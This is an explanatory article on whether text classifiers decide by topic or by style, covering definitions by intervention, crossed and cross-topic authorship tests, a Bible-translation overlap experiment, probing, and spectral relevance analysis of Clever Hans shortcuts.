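# Separating topic-driven from style-driven decisions in text classifiers with disentangled representations

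## What does it mean for a classifier to decide by topic or by style?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing. Email services use classifiers to filter spam, and literary scholars use them to work out who wrote an unsigned text. A classifier can base its label on a text's topic (what it is about) or its style (how it is written). The usual measure of quality, the share of correct labels on texts held back from training, does not show which it used. One proposed remedy is to store topic and style in separate codes and see which code a decision depends on. This is most often done with a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses a text into a few numbers and rebuilds the text from them. Judging this remedy requires a definition of topic-driven and style-driven decisions.

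Most current classifiers work in two steps. An encoder *h* turns the text *x* into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called an embedding or a representation. A second component *c* turns the embedding into a score, so the prediction is *c(h(x))*, in the notation of *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). With two labels, the score is a single number, the logit. A positive logit gives one label and a negative logit the other. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2 means about 88%.

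Developers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters to minimize a loss, a number that grows with the classifier's errors on labelled examples. The loss doesn't measure why the classifier gives an answer, so relying on any property of the texts that correlates with the label will reduce it.

### Topic, style and confounds

Topic is what a text is about. Many papers instead use the broader term "content", which also covers the claims a text makes about its subject. Style is how the author wrote the text, including word choice, syntax, punctuation, register and format. A cue is any property of the input that changes the classifier's output.

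*Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that wrongly labels a document as the work of Sir Arthur Conan Doyle because it had linked Doyle with detective fiction in training. The document could be, for example, an Agatha Christie story with a corpse and a detective. If Doyle was the only crime writer in the training data, those two features were enough to identify his work in that data, so the classifier did not need to learn anything about his prose style.

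Man and colleagues call this problem content confounding. A confound is a correlation in the data that lets one cue stand in for another. The simplest case, which Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues mention in *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, is an author who only ever writes about one topic. For such an author, a test set from the same collection contains the same correlation, so a classifier that uses only topic will still pass. *Does It Capture STEL?* (2021), a paper on a test for models of style, likewise notes that a model that correctly uses style can be indistinguishable from one that uses topic.

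Topic can also affect features that don't name a subject, such as letter pairs and function words. Wang's *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, a survey of the literature up to September 2026, gives the example of a writer whose surviving texts are about theatre. The letter pair "th" will be too frequent in that writer's profile, so a classifier using the profile will favour other people's texts about theatre, or about theory. Wang also reports a study by Mikros and Argiri of two Greek journalists who both wrote on culture and politics. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, has long treated function words (grammatical words such as "and" or "of") as free of topic, but four of the ten frequent ones in the study varied with it. When Mikros and Argiri kept only 22 measures that did not vary with topic, a classifier's accuracy at guessing the topic fell from 79.5% to 49%,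 which is chance, while its accuracy at guessing the author fell only from 96% to 93%. The remaining measures therefore still carried enough style to distinguish the two journalists. Distinguishing two authors is easy, though, so the result is weak evidence about how well such measures would work for fifty.

### The several meanings of "style"

The word "style" is more ambiguous than "topic". In authorship research, it usually means the choices that recur across everything a person writes. Linguists also use it for register, the way language varies with the situation, such as a courtroom speech or a chat between friends. Research on style transfer aims to rewrite a sentence so that one attribute changes and the rest stay the same. *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of that field, notes that a style is in practice whatever attribute a dataset has labels for. Formality and politeness are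 common choices.

These meanings overlap but are not identical. *Textual Stylistic Variation* (Karlgren, 2010) places them on a scale. The rules of the language bind every writer, the conventions of a genre are somewhat less binding, and individual authors have the most freedom in how they organise and elaborate their material. It can be hard to place a measured difference on this scale. Wang discusses an analysis by the linguist Jack Grieve of two columnists on the same newspaper. Function words separated their columns well, but mainly because one columnist tended to narrate and the other to expound. An apparent difference in personal style may therefore reflect a preference for a slightly different register.

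How style is defined also affects which model ranks higher. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, scores 40 models in two ways. The operational score averages results on the field's existing tasks, most of which are about authorship. The definitional score is based on a stated definition of style and gives weight to ignoring content. LUAR-CRUD was trained to place texts by the same author close together, while StyleDistance was trained on synthetic texts matched in content but different in style. LUAR-CRUD did slightly better on the operational score (50.8 to 49.3), but StyleDistance did better on the definitional score (56.1 to 43.6). Rivera Soto and colleagues say this is probably because models like LUAR benefit from features entangled with content.

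Sentiment, meaning whether a text praises or blames, is hard to classify as topic or style. John and colleagues, who built one of the early models with separate style and content vectors in 2019, treated a sentence's sentiment as its style (quoted in *style definitions*, a discontinued list of how different papers use the word). *Style Matters! Investigating Linguistic Style in Online Communities* (2022) instead removed sentiment features from its style classifiers, on the suspicion that they leak content. A good argument for removing them is that changing "the plot is gripping" to "the plot is dull" changes what the sentence claims. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) points out that this contradicts the assumption, common in style transfer, that style and content vary independently. By the definitions above, sentiment is neither topic nor style, because the changed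 review is still about the same film and may keep the same syntax.

A claim to have separated topic from style therefore means little unless we know what the researchers counted as style. A model whose "style" code holds sentiment has separated praise and blame from the rest of the sentence, but this isn't evidence that it can isolate an author's punctuation. We also shouldn't expect perfect separation for every kind of text. Karlgren observes that legal matters tend to be written in legal jargon rather than in hexameter, and doubts that form and content can be cleanly divided except in special cases.

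One workable approach is to define style as the features an editor could change without fundamentally altering the core meaning, as *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written peer reviews, does. This definition doesn't settle every borderline case, but it lets us discuss specific edits instead of arguing over terms. The same approach works for decisions.

### Topic-driven and style-driven decisions

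A classifier's decision about a text is topic-driven if changing the topic while holding the style fixed would flip the label, but changing the style while holding the topic fixed would not. The decision is style-driven if the change in style would flip the label but the change in topic would not. These are definitions by intervention, because they refer to what would happen to the output if someone altered the input, not to what tends to occur together in a collection of texts.

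A very small classifier shows what the definitions imply. Let *t* be a number between −1 and 1 that is high when a story is about detection, and *s* another that is high when the prose resembles Doyle's. The classifier computes

logit = 2*t* + *s*

and answers "Doyle" when the logit is positive. Reversing the sign of *t* stands for replacing the topic with its opposite, and reversing the sign of *s* does the same for style.

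| *t* | *s* | Logit | Logit with *t* reversed | Logit with *s* reversed | The decision is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −1.6 | 1.6 | topic-driven |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | style-driven |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.2 | −2.4 | 2.4 | topic-driven |

Only reversing *t* flips the label when *t* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2, and only reversing *s* flips it when *t* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.9. The bottom row is the Christie story, whose style counts against Doyle but is outweighed by its topic.

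So one fixed rule yields both kinds of decision. The classifier as a whole is not topic-driven, even though its weight on topic is twice its weight on style. A decision is topic-driven exactly when 2|*t*| is larger than |*s*|, and style-driven when it is smaller. (The product of the logits before and after reversing *t* is *s*² − 4*t*², which is negative when the reversal changes the sign.) If *t* and *s* were spread evenly and independently over their range, a quarter of all decisions would be style-driven. A decision type is a group of decisions that a classifier reaches from the same kind of cue, and this classifier has two.

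Real classifiers don't always decide by topic alone or style alone. Under the rule logit = *t* × *s*, reversing either topic (*t*) or style (*s*) flips every label, so each decision depends on both. Under 2*t* + *s* + 4, the constant is so large that no reversal changes the label. Each decision therefore falls into one of four cases: the label flips with topic only, with style only, with either one, or with neither. The terms "topic-driven" and "style-driven" cover only the first two.

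The outcome also depends on the size of the change. In the earlier example with *t* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2, setting *t* to zero instead of reversing it gives a logit of 0.2, which is still positive, so the label stays the same. An auditor who blanks out the topic words can therefore reach a different conclusion about the same decision than one who swaps in a different topic, even if neither makes a mistake. Real texts are harder to test because a detective story has no single opposite and few edits change only one thing.

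A cue can also change the score without changing any label. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example. Let *T* be 1 if a text has the property of interest and 0 if it does not, and let *N* be a nuisance, some other property that may be correlated with it. Compare the scores *T* and *T* + α*N*, where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the second score is 1 or 1.5 for texts that have the property and 0 or 0.5 for texts that lack it. Both scores rank every positive text above every negative one, so both get a perfect AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one), even though only the second responds to the nuisance. With a cut-off at 0.75, *N* changes no decisions here, but it could change decisions about texts closer to the boundary. No measurement of accuracy could have revealed this difference between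 the two scores.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers check what a classifier's embedding contains with a probe, a small model that they train on the frozen embeddings to predict some property, such as topic. A probe that predicts topic well shows that the embedding contains topic information, but not that the classifier uses it to decide.

A probe can recover information that a classifier doesn't use. If the embedding in the small classifier above had a third number *u*, recording whether the story is set in London, and the rule stayed 2*t* + *s*, a probe would recover *u* perfectly, but changing *u* would never affect the label. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, a network that adds three numbers *i*, *j* and *k*. One internal unit holds *i* + *j*, another holds *k*, and a third holds the full sum. Only the third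 is connected to the output, although probes recover the values in the other two perfectly.

Trained models can also encode information that does not help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one model's sentence vectors with 82.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 82.4% for the same model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the models started with.

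To find out whether a model uses a property, one has to remove that property and measure the effect. Elazar and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the direction it relied on from the embedding, and repeated both steps until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they had BERT predict words from what remained. Their probe for the beginning of a phrase was 85% accurate, compared with 59% for guessing, but deleting the property barely changed word prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Deleting the part of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. So BERT's final step used parts of speech but made no visible use of phrase beginnings, even though a probe could detect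 both.

Deleting syntactic dependency labels lowered accuracy the most, from 94.1% to 7.1%, but it required removing 738 directions. Removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy to 12.3%, so most of the drop comes from damage to the embedding rather than from the loss of the labels.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another way a probe can mislead: it may succeed by detecting a property that is merely correlated with the one it is named after. In authorship classification, a "style" probe could be detecting topic if each author in its training data writes about only one subject. Probes are still useful for ruling things out. If no probe of any kind can find topic in an embedding, nothing downstream of that embedding can be using topic.

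### Why an auditor cares

Whether a classifier should decide by topic or by style depends on the task. When the task is to identify who wrote a story, style is the evidence and topic is a confound. A filter for advertisements for illegal drugs should instead decide by topic and ignore the posters' spelling habits. In either case, a classifier that relies on the confound does well only while the confound remains correlated with the correct label.

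A classifier can perform much worse when topic no longer predicts the label. Wang describes an experiment by Bischoff and colleagues on fan fiction, in which each author wrote within one fictional world in the training data and a different one in the test data. The accuracy of a simple classifier based on three-letter sequences fell from 100% to 44.6%. In another experiment in Wang's survey, a model judged whether two Reddit texts had the same author. Its AUROC was 0.79 when the texts by different authors came from anywhere on the site, but 0.58 when they came from the same conversation, where guessing would score 0.5. In *Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a classifier of Bible translations fell from 94.9% to 55.3% once both translations covered the same passages.

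A classifier that relies on a confound can also treat people unequally. Klein trained linear probes to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies. In the training data, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, close to the proportions in the original collection. Nearly all the probes were almost perfectly accurate. Klein then had a language model swap the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in each biography and leave the rest unchanged. Among probes of equivalent accuracy, the swap moved the occupation score by between 9% and 42% of the distance between the average surgeon and the average nurse. With balanced training data, the net shift mostly disappeared, which suggests that it came from the correlation between gender and occupation in the training data, not from the biographies themselves.

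Style is no safer than topic in this respect. Wegmann and colleagues applied several style embeddings, trained only to recognise individual authors, to essays from an English test for foreign students. The essays clustered by the writers' native language. A detector or grading tool built on such an embedding could sort people by native language, even if its developers never gave it that label.

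## How can a test show which of the two a classifier uses?

A crossed test keeps the link between topic and label in the training data but breaks it in the test data. Suppose that in the training data author A writes only about topic P and author B only about topic Q. An ordinary test uses new texts with the same pairings, while a crossed test uses texts by A about Q and by B about P. A classifier that uses only style will score about the same on both tests, but the accuracy of one that uses only topic will fall from 100% to 0%, because each topic is now paired with the other author.

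A classifier that uses both will score somewhere in between. Take the rule logit = 2*t* + *s* again, where *t* measures topic and *s* measures style. Suppose that in the ordinary test both always have the sign that fits the author, so the rule gets every text right. Crossing the topics reverses the sign of *t*, so the answer stays right only where the decision is style-driven. That was a quarter of the texts when *t* and *s* were spread evenly and independently, so accuracy falls to 25%. A classifier that had merely failed to learn style would be guessing and would score about 50%, so a score well below that on a crossed test is evidence that the classifier uses topic.

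### Swapping topics between authors

Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, ran a crossed test on fan fiction, which fans set in an existing fictional world (a fandom). This is the experiment in which accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%. For each trial, they chose two authors with stories in the same two fandoms. They trained a classifier on one author's stories from the first fandom and the other author's stories from the second, then tested it on 500-word extracts, once with the same pairing and once with the fandoms swapped. For comparison, they ran a conventional experiment that used both authors' stories from both fandoms in training and testing.

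The classifiers below all count three-letter sequences. Naive Bayes adds up each sequence's evidence as if it were independent of the others, and a support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that best separates the two authors' texts. In the masked version, asterisks replace the less frequent words, which removes most of the subject-specific vocabulary.

| Classifier | Both authors in both fandoms | One fandom each, same pairing | One fandom each, swapped |
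|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 95.3% | 100% | 44.6% |
| SVM | 96.8% | 98.9% | 67.4% |
| SVM, masked text | 96.7% | 97.2% | 90.1% |

In the conventional experiment, the three classifiers scored within two points of each other. After the swap, 45 points separated the best from the worst. The choice of features alone doesn't determine whether a classifier relies on topic or style, since naive Bayes and the plain SVM used the same letter sequences and their scores fell by very different amounts. Wang argues from results like these that no feature is independent of topic in itself, and that its independence also depends on its encoding, the rule that turns it into a score, and the test.

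The masking method also matters, since a version that kept the outer letters of words fell to 67.3%, no better than no masking. When Bischoff and colleagues included a few counterexamples in training, with 600 extracts of each usual pairing and 10 of each reverse pairing, the SVM's loss under the swap shrank from 31.5 points to 15.4, although these training sets were also about three times as large. Naive Bayes still lost 48.5 points.

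Writers in a fandom share conventions as well as characters and settings, so a fandom is not purely a topic. Wang quotes the organisers of a competition that used such data, who described fandom as "a mixture of topic and literary genre". The experiment therefore shows that the classifiers relied on the fandom, but not how much of that reliance was on topic alone.

### Counting the errors that topic causes

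Accuracy on a crossed test can also fall for reasons unrelated to topic, such as when the authors' styles are hard to tell apart. *The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) introduces a crossed test that separates these errors from those caused by topic. It divides the authors into two groups of equal size. In training, the classifier gets texts on topic 1 from the first group and on topic 2 from the second. In testing, the groups swap topics. The classifier never receives the group or topic labels.

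Suppose the classifier attributes a test text to the wrong author. If that author is in the same group as the true one, topic is an unlikely reason, because everyone in that group wrote about the other topic in training. If that author is in the other group, topic may well be the reason, because that group wrote all the training texts on the test text's topic. Altakrori and colleagues call these same-group and cross-group errors.

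The task was applied to 508 *Guardian* articles by 13 columnists, using 12 columnists in each run and 100 random arrangements of authors and topics. Guessing would give 8.3% correct answers, 41.7% same-group errors and 50% cross-group errors.

Some cross-group errors would occur even if topic played no part. Of the 11 possible wrong authors, five are in the same group and six in the other, so we would expect about six cross-group errors for every five same-group ones. The last column below subtracts this expected number of cross-group errors, which is a rough estimate because some pairs of writers are easier to confuse than others. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive items, such as letters or words.

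| Features | Correct | Same-group errors | Cross-group errors | Cross-group errors above expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word *n*-grams | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 20.1 points |
| Character *n*-grams | 70.1% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 15.0 points |
| 371 stylometric features | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 2.4 points |
| Part-of-speech *n*-grams | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 2.8 points |
| Masked words, stylometric features and parts of speech together | 83.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 2.0 points |
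| BERT, one language model per author | 52.1% | 8.4% | 39.6% | 29.5 points |

Word *n*-grams and stylometric features have almost the same accuracy but fail for different reasons. Word *n*-grams identify authors well unless the topic is misleading, whereas stylometric features are barely affected by topic but capture too little of each author's style. Masking rare words would therefore help the *n*-grams, while the stylometric set needs more features.

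BERT and a classifier using parts of speech had nearly the same accuracy, 71.1% and 71.0%, on a standard test with topics absent from training. On the topic confusion task, however, BERT made more than twice as many cross-group errors. This result is from 2021, and the model was trained on a few articles per author, so it's weak evidence about current language models.

### Testing the features themselves

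A crossed collection of texts can also show which features vary with topic before anyone trains a classifier. Mikros and Argiri did this in *Investigating topic influence in authorship attribution* (2007), using 200 Greek newspaper articles, 50 for each combination of two authors and two topics. For each of 68 features, they ran an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation is associated with the author, with the topic, and with the combination of the two.

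Of the ten function words, four varied with topic, five distinguished neither authors nor topics, and only *kai* ("and") varied with author but not with topic. Average sentence length didn't differ between culture and politics, so it would pass a simple check for topic effects. But one author, Boukalas, wrote longer sentences than the other, Maronitis, about culture and shorter ones about politics. A classifier that learned from articles about culture to associate longer sentences with Boukalas would get the difference backwards in articles about politics.

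Two problems weaken these findings somewhat. With 68 features and the usual 5% threshold, about three would appear to vary with topic by chance alone. Mikros and Argiri also chose their 22 topic-neutral measures using the same 200 articles whose topics they then tried to guess, so the fall to chance accuracy was partly a result of that selection.

### When new topics are not new

Swapping topics requires authors who have written about each other's subjects. Researchers more often run a cross-topic test, which only requires test topics that are absent from the training data. In this test, topic no longer helps the classifier, but it doesn't point to the wrong answer as it would in a swap. The test also depends on the topics really being new.

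In cross-topic tests, the topics in the training and test data often overlap. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) call this topic leakage in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*. They found it in fan fiction from the PAN competitions of 2020 and 2021, a standard benchmark for authorship research. They averaged the embeddings of all stories in each fandom and measured the cosine similarity between the averages, where 1 means that two fandoms point in the same direction. Random splits could put *X-Men: Evolution* in the training data and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test data, with a similarity of 0.971, or separate *Star Wars* from *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* (0.961). These figures are less extreme than they look, because the average similarity between training and test fandoms was already 0.841.

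To reduce leakage between the training and test data, they discard fandoms that resemble each other before splitting the data. They start with the fandom least similar to the rest, then repeatedly add the one with the lowest leakage score, which is the product of its average and its highest similarity to the fandoms already in the set. With 70 fandoms, the most similar training and test pair then had a similarity of 0.872.

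To see whether this mattered, Sawatphol and colleagues built a model that was supposed to fail on new topics. It masks the most frequent words, most of them grammatical, and compares only the rest. Its AUROC was 0.961 on random selections of fandoms and 0.950 on the filtered selection. So even after the filtering, a model restricted mainly to content words still did very well on a test it was supposed to fail.

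One likely explanation is that the task lets models use topics that were absent from training. The models had to judge whether two texts share an author, and they can do this using unusual words that appear in both texts. Wang reports that in these competitions, pairs by the same author were more similar in topic than pairs by different authors, so topic similarity helps predict the label even when the topics are new. The content words may also partly reflect style, since authors choose among synonyms. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

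Sawatphol and colleagues also suggest measuring a model's reliance on topic by the difference between its scores on random and filtered data. However, the content-word model, which was built to depend on topic, fell only from 0.874 to 0.852 on their combined score, so a small drop is poor evidence that another model ignores topic. Filtering had a clearer benefit for comparing models, because it made their ranking more consistent across splits (an average correlation of 0.92, against 0.86 for random selections).

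### Measuring how much the content gives away

The link between topic and label can also be partial, as when an author writes mostly, but not only, about theatre. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues published an experiment in which they vary the strength of this link in steps, using Bible translations as the styles and five-verse passages as the content. They measure the link using information theory.

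The entropy of a label measures how uncertain we are about it before seeing anything else. For a style label *S* it is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the share of texts in style *s*. With two equally common styles the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. The conditional entropy H(S|C) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know the content *C*, here the passage. The difference between the two is the mutual information,

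I(C;S) = H(S) − H(S|C),

which measures how much the passage tells us about the style. Liu and colleagues define the overlap as

α = 1 − I(C;S)/H(S).

At α = 0, each passage appears in only one translation, so the passage alone determines the label. At α = 1, every passage appears in all translations, so the passage gives no information about the label.

Take two translations with 100 passages each, of which 60 are shared and 40 are exclusive to each translation. There are 200 texts. The 120 texts of shared passages could come from either translation, so each leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The 80 texts of exclusive passages leave none. So

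H(S|C) = (120/200) × 1 + (80/200) × 0 = 0.6 bit,

I(C;S) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bit, and α = 1 − 0.4/1 = 0.6.

The overlap equals the share of each translation's passages that all translations have in common. This holds for any number of translations *k*, because H(S) is log₂ *k* and H(S|C) is α log₂ *k*, so log₂ *k* cancels out.

### The Bible experiment

Liu and colleagues trained classifiers based on RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, at six levels of overlap and tested each one at all six. These are the results for two translations, the American Standard Version and the Darby Bible, averaged over three training runs.

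| Overlap in training | Tested at the same overlap | Tested at α = 0 | Tested at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 88.5% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| 1.0 | 86.7% | 87.4% | 86.7% |

The usual measure, accuracy on test data that resemble the training data, ranks the classifiers almost backwards. The highest-scoring classifier is close to guessing when content no longer helps, while the lowest-scoring one keeps its accuracy at both extremes. However, using only style lowers accuracy while content still predicts the label. Under that condition, the classifier trained at α = 1 is 7.5 points worse than the one trained at α = 0.

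Test sets may differ in difficulty, so Liu and colleagues also compared the classifiers in pairs, testing each at the other's training overlap. The classifier with the higher training overlap did better in 93% of these comparisons, by 15.4 points on average. For the two extremes, the advantage was 32.1 points (87.4 − 55.3).

No passage appeared in both training and test data, so the classifiers can't have memorised which translation a passage belonged to and must have used broader features of the content. Liu and colleagues assigned the exclusive passages sequentially. If they followed the order of the Bible, then at α = 0 one translation supplied the first half and the other the second, and the classifier could learn to distinguish the earlier books from the later ones by subject.

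We can check this against the published accuracies. Suppose a classifier learns only that the first half belongs to the American Standard Version and the second half to Darby. We test it on the example with α = 0.6, drawn from a pool of 200 passages. Passages 1 to 40 appear only in the American Standard Version, passages 41 to 80 appear only in Darby, and 60 of the remaining passages appear in both. The classifier is right on all of the first 40, wrong on all of the next 40, and right on one of the two versions of each shared passage. It therefore gets 100 of the 200 test texts right, or 50%. For overlaps of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the same calculation gives 100%, 80%, 60%, 50%, 50% and 50%. The classifier trained at α = 0 scored 94.9%, 82.2%, 63.8%, 56.2%, 55.1% and 55.3%.

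The match is close enough to suggest that this classifier relied mainly on which part of the Bible a passage came from. It also suggests a flaw in the test's design. At intermediate overlaps, the test changes both how many passages the translations share and which parts of the Bible go with which translation, so it is partly a swap. The results at α = 1 don't have this problem, because every passage there appears in both translations.

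With more translations, the classifiers trained at α = 0 did learn some style. With five, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 52.1% at α = 1, where a classifier using only content would score 20%. Some of the added translations may be easier to recognise. Liu and colleagues had excluded near-duplicates and translations with very distinctive language, so the size of the drop depends partly on their selection. If the styles had been more obvious, the classifiers might have relied less on content.

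### What remains in the representation

Liu and colleagues also examined how much content the classifiers kept. They froze each classifier, took the 256 numbers it computes just before its decision, and trained a linear map for each of two translations so that the two versions of a passage would be close together. Then they took a passage in one translation and checked whether its nearest neighbour in the other was the same passage. The passages matched more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained at α = 0 and less than 10% of the time for those trained at α = 1.

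All the classifiers began with a high retrieval score because of RoBERTa's original training. With two translations, the score after 20 passes through the training data was below 20% at α = 1 and still above 80% at α = 0. Training on shared passages thus seems to remove content gradually, while training on separate passages favors keeping it.

A low score doesn't show that the representation has lost all information about topic. Recognising one exact passage is much harder than recognising that it is about law or a battle, and a representation could lose the detail needed to identify the passage but keep enough to identify its topic. The maps are also linear, so a more flexible probe might recover more. A random guess among *n* passages is right once in *n* times, so even a score just under 10% can be far above chance. The accuracies at α = 1 are better evidence about what the classifiers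 use.

The study's stated limits are that it covers one model, one kind of text and six levels of overlap, and that α treats two passages as either identical or different. Two accounts of the same battle count as different content, although a classifier could easily apply a cue from one to the other. α therefore doesn't measure how different the subjects are when it is 0, or how much topic the translations share when the overlap is partial.

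### From averages to single decisions

All these tests need unusual texts. Parallel translations exist for few kinds of writing, and collections in which every author covers every topic are rare and small. Wang describes one with 21 American students who each wrote in six genres on six topics. Three of the most cited studies of topic in authorship research use this collection, so their agreement doesn't count as three independent confirmations. Its results suggest that topic may not be the largest confound, since accuracy was 94% on a topic absent from training but 82% on an absent genre.

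*Estimating the Influence of Sequentially Correlated Literary Properties in Textual Classification* (Yoffe, Dershowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs neither crossed nor parallel texts. Because neighbouring passages of a book tend to share a theme, the method measures how strongly a classifier's labels resemble each other at each distance along the text, then generates random label sequences with the same pattern. These sequences show what any slowly changing property could produce, and a classification that doesn't stand out from them may be due to theme. In the paper's experiments on English prose, supervised and neural models were more likely to mistake shared themes for style. But the test can't isolate topic, because it detects any continuity, including that produced by one author writing several chapters in a row. Like the crossed tests, it evaluates a whole set of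 labels at once.

Classifiers with the same average accuracy can behave very differently. Suppose a classifier is used to identify which of two translations a passage comes from, and it scores 50% on passages that all appear in both. It may give both versions of every passage the same label, so it gets one of each pair right and the translation never affects the label. Or it may get both versions right for half the passages and both wrong for the other half, so the translation always affects the label.

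The published average accuracies set a lower limit on the share of passages whose label changes with the translation. A passage whose two versions get the same label contributes one correct answer, so accuracy can exceed 50% only if the classifier gets both versions right more often than both wrong. The gap between the shares of passages with both right and both wrong must be twice the excess over 50%. For the classifier trained at α = 1, with 86.7% accuracy, the label must therefore change for at least 73% of passages. For the one trained at α = 0, the limit is only about 11%. Checking each pair would show which passages these are.

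Different translations of the same text can test only half of the definition of a style-driven decision, that the decision changes when the style changes. Testing the other half, that the decision stays the same when only the topic changes, would require prose by the same translator, with the same syntax and register, about a different topic. A different passage from the same translation is a poor substitute because it differs in much more than topic.

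## Do a classifier's decisions fall into a few types?

An auditor who wants to know what a classifier relies on has to look at many decisions. A common approach is to compute an explanation for each decision, such as the words that raised its score, and then look for groups of similar explanations. Auditors hope to find a few separate groups that match topic and style.

Whether a classifier's explanations form clear groups is a separate question from whether it makes both topic-driven and style-driven decisions. The explanations might form clear groups that all concern topic, such as one for war films and another for romances. Or the classifier might make many decisions of both kinds, with so many borderline cases that no gap separates them. The definitions of topic-driven and style-driven decisions don't require such a gap.

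### Spectral relevance analysis

The best-known method for finding such groups of decisions comes from image recognition. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters explanations of a classifier's decisions instead of its inputs.

It starts by computing a relevance map for each image, which divides the classifier's score among the pixels. The calculation runs backwards through the network from the output. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

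R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j,

where R_j is the relevance of unit *j* and z_ij is what unit *i* contributed to it. If two units contributed 2 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 6, they receive 4 and 2. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the score.

Preprocessing then shrinks every map to the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

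Spectral clustering then turns the maps into a network by linking each map to those most similar to it. Let *W* be a table with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and let *D* be a diagonal table with each map's number of links. The groups can be read from the eigenvalues of

L = D − W,

which are the numbers λ for which some non-zero vector *v* satisfies Lv = λv. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links, which makes these eigenvalues small but not zero. The method therefore looks for an eigengap, a sudden jump in the sorted eigenvalues, and takes the number of eigenvalues before the jump as the number of groups.

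Six maps are enough to show how this works:

| How the six maps are linked | Eigenvalues of *L* |
|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Two triangles joined by one link | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |
| A single chain | 0, 0.27, 1, 2, 3, 3.73 |

Both pairs of triangles have a large jump after the second eigenvalue, which correctly indicates two groups. The chain is a continuum, and its eigenvalues rise gradually. Its second eigenvalue is even smaller than that of the joined triangles, so a small eigenvalue isn't evidence of a group unless a jump follows it. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version of *L* that adjusts for the number of links.)

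The eigengap can also miss real groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues reproduce a textbook example with points drawn from four bell-shaped distributions, centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. The eigenvalues clearly indicate four groups when the standard deviation is 0.2 or 0.4, but at 0.8 the distributions overlap so much that no clear gap remains.

### The horse pictures

SpRAy's best-known result concerns a classifier of photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection with 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a copyright notice from the website they came from. The classifier, an older design based on statistics of small image patches, had learned to use the tag to recognize horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

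For this classifier, SpRAy separated the horse pictures into four groups. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups depended on the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. The four groups therefore corresponded to only three kinds of cue. The source tag produced two groups because SpRAy compares maps cell by cell and the tag's position depends on the shape of the picture. The eigenvalues were also slightly ambiguous, with jumps after both the third and the fourth.

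Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the role of the tag by editing the pictures. When they removed it from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". A deep neural network did not use the tag, and its explanations for horse pictures formed one connected cloud. The two classifiers had almost the same average precision on horses (80.5% and 81.6%), so their scores did not reveal the difference.

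Manual inspection had already found the tag, but SpRAy led to the discovery of a new cue. The deep network needed square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes this usually produced a strip of plain sky, and one group of explanations had its relevance on that strip. Every other way of making the pictures square lowered the aeroplane score, random noise most of all, but the network did not rely mainly on the strip to recognise aeroplanes. A separate group of explanations can therefore reveal a cue that affects the score without deciding the label.

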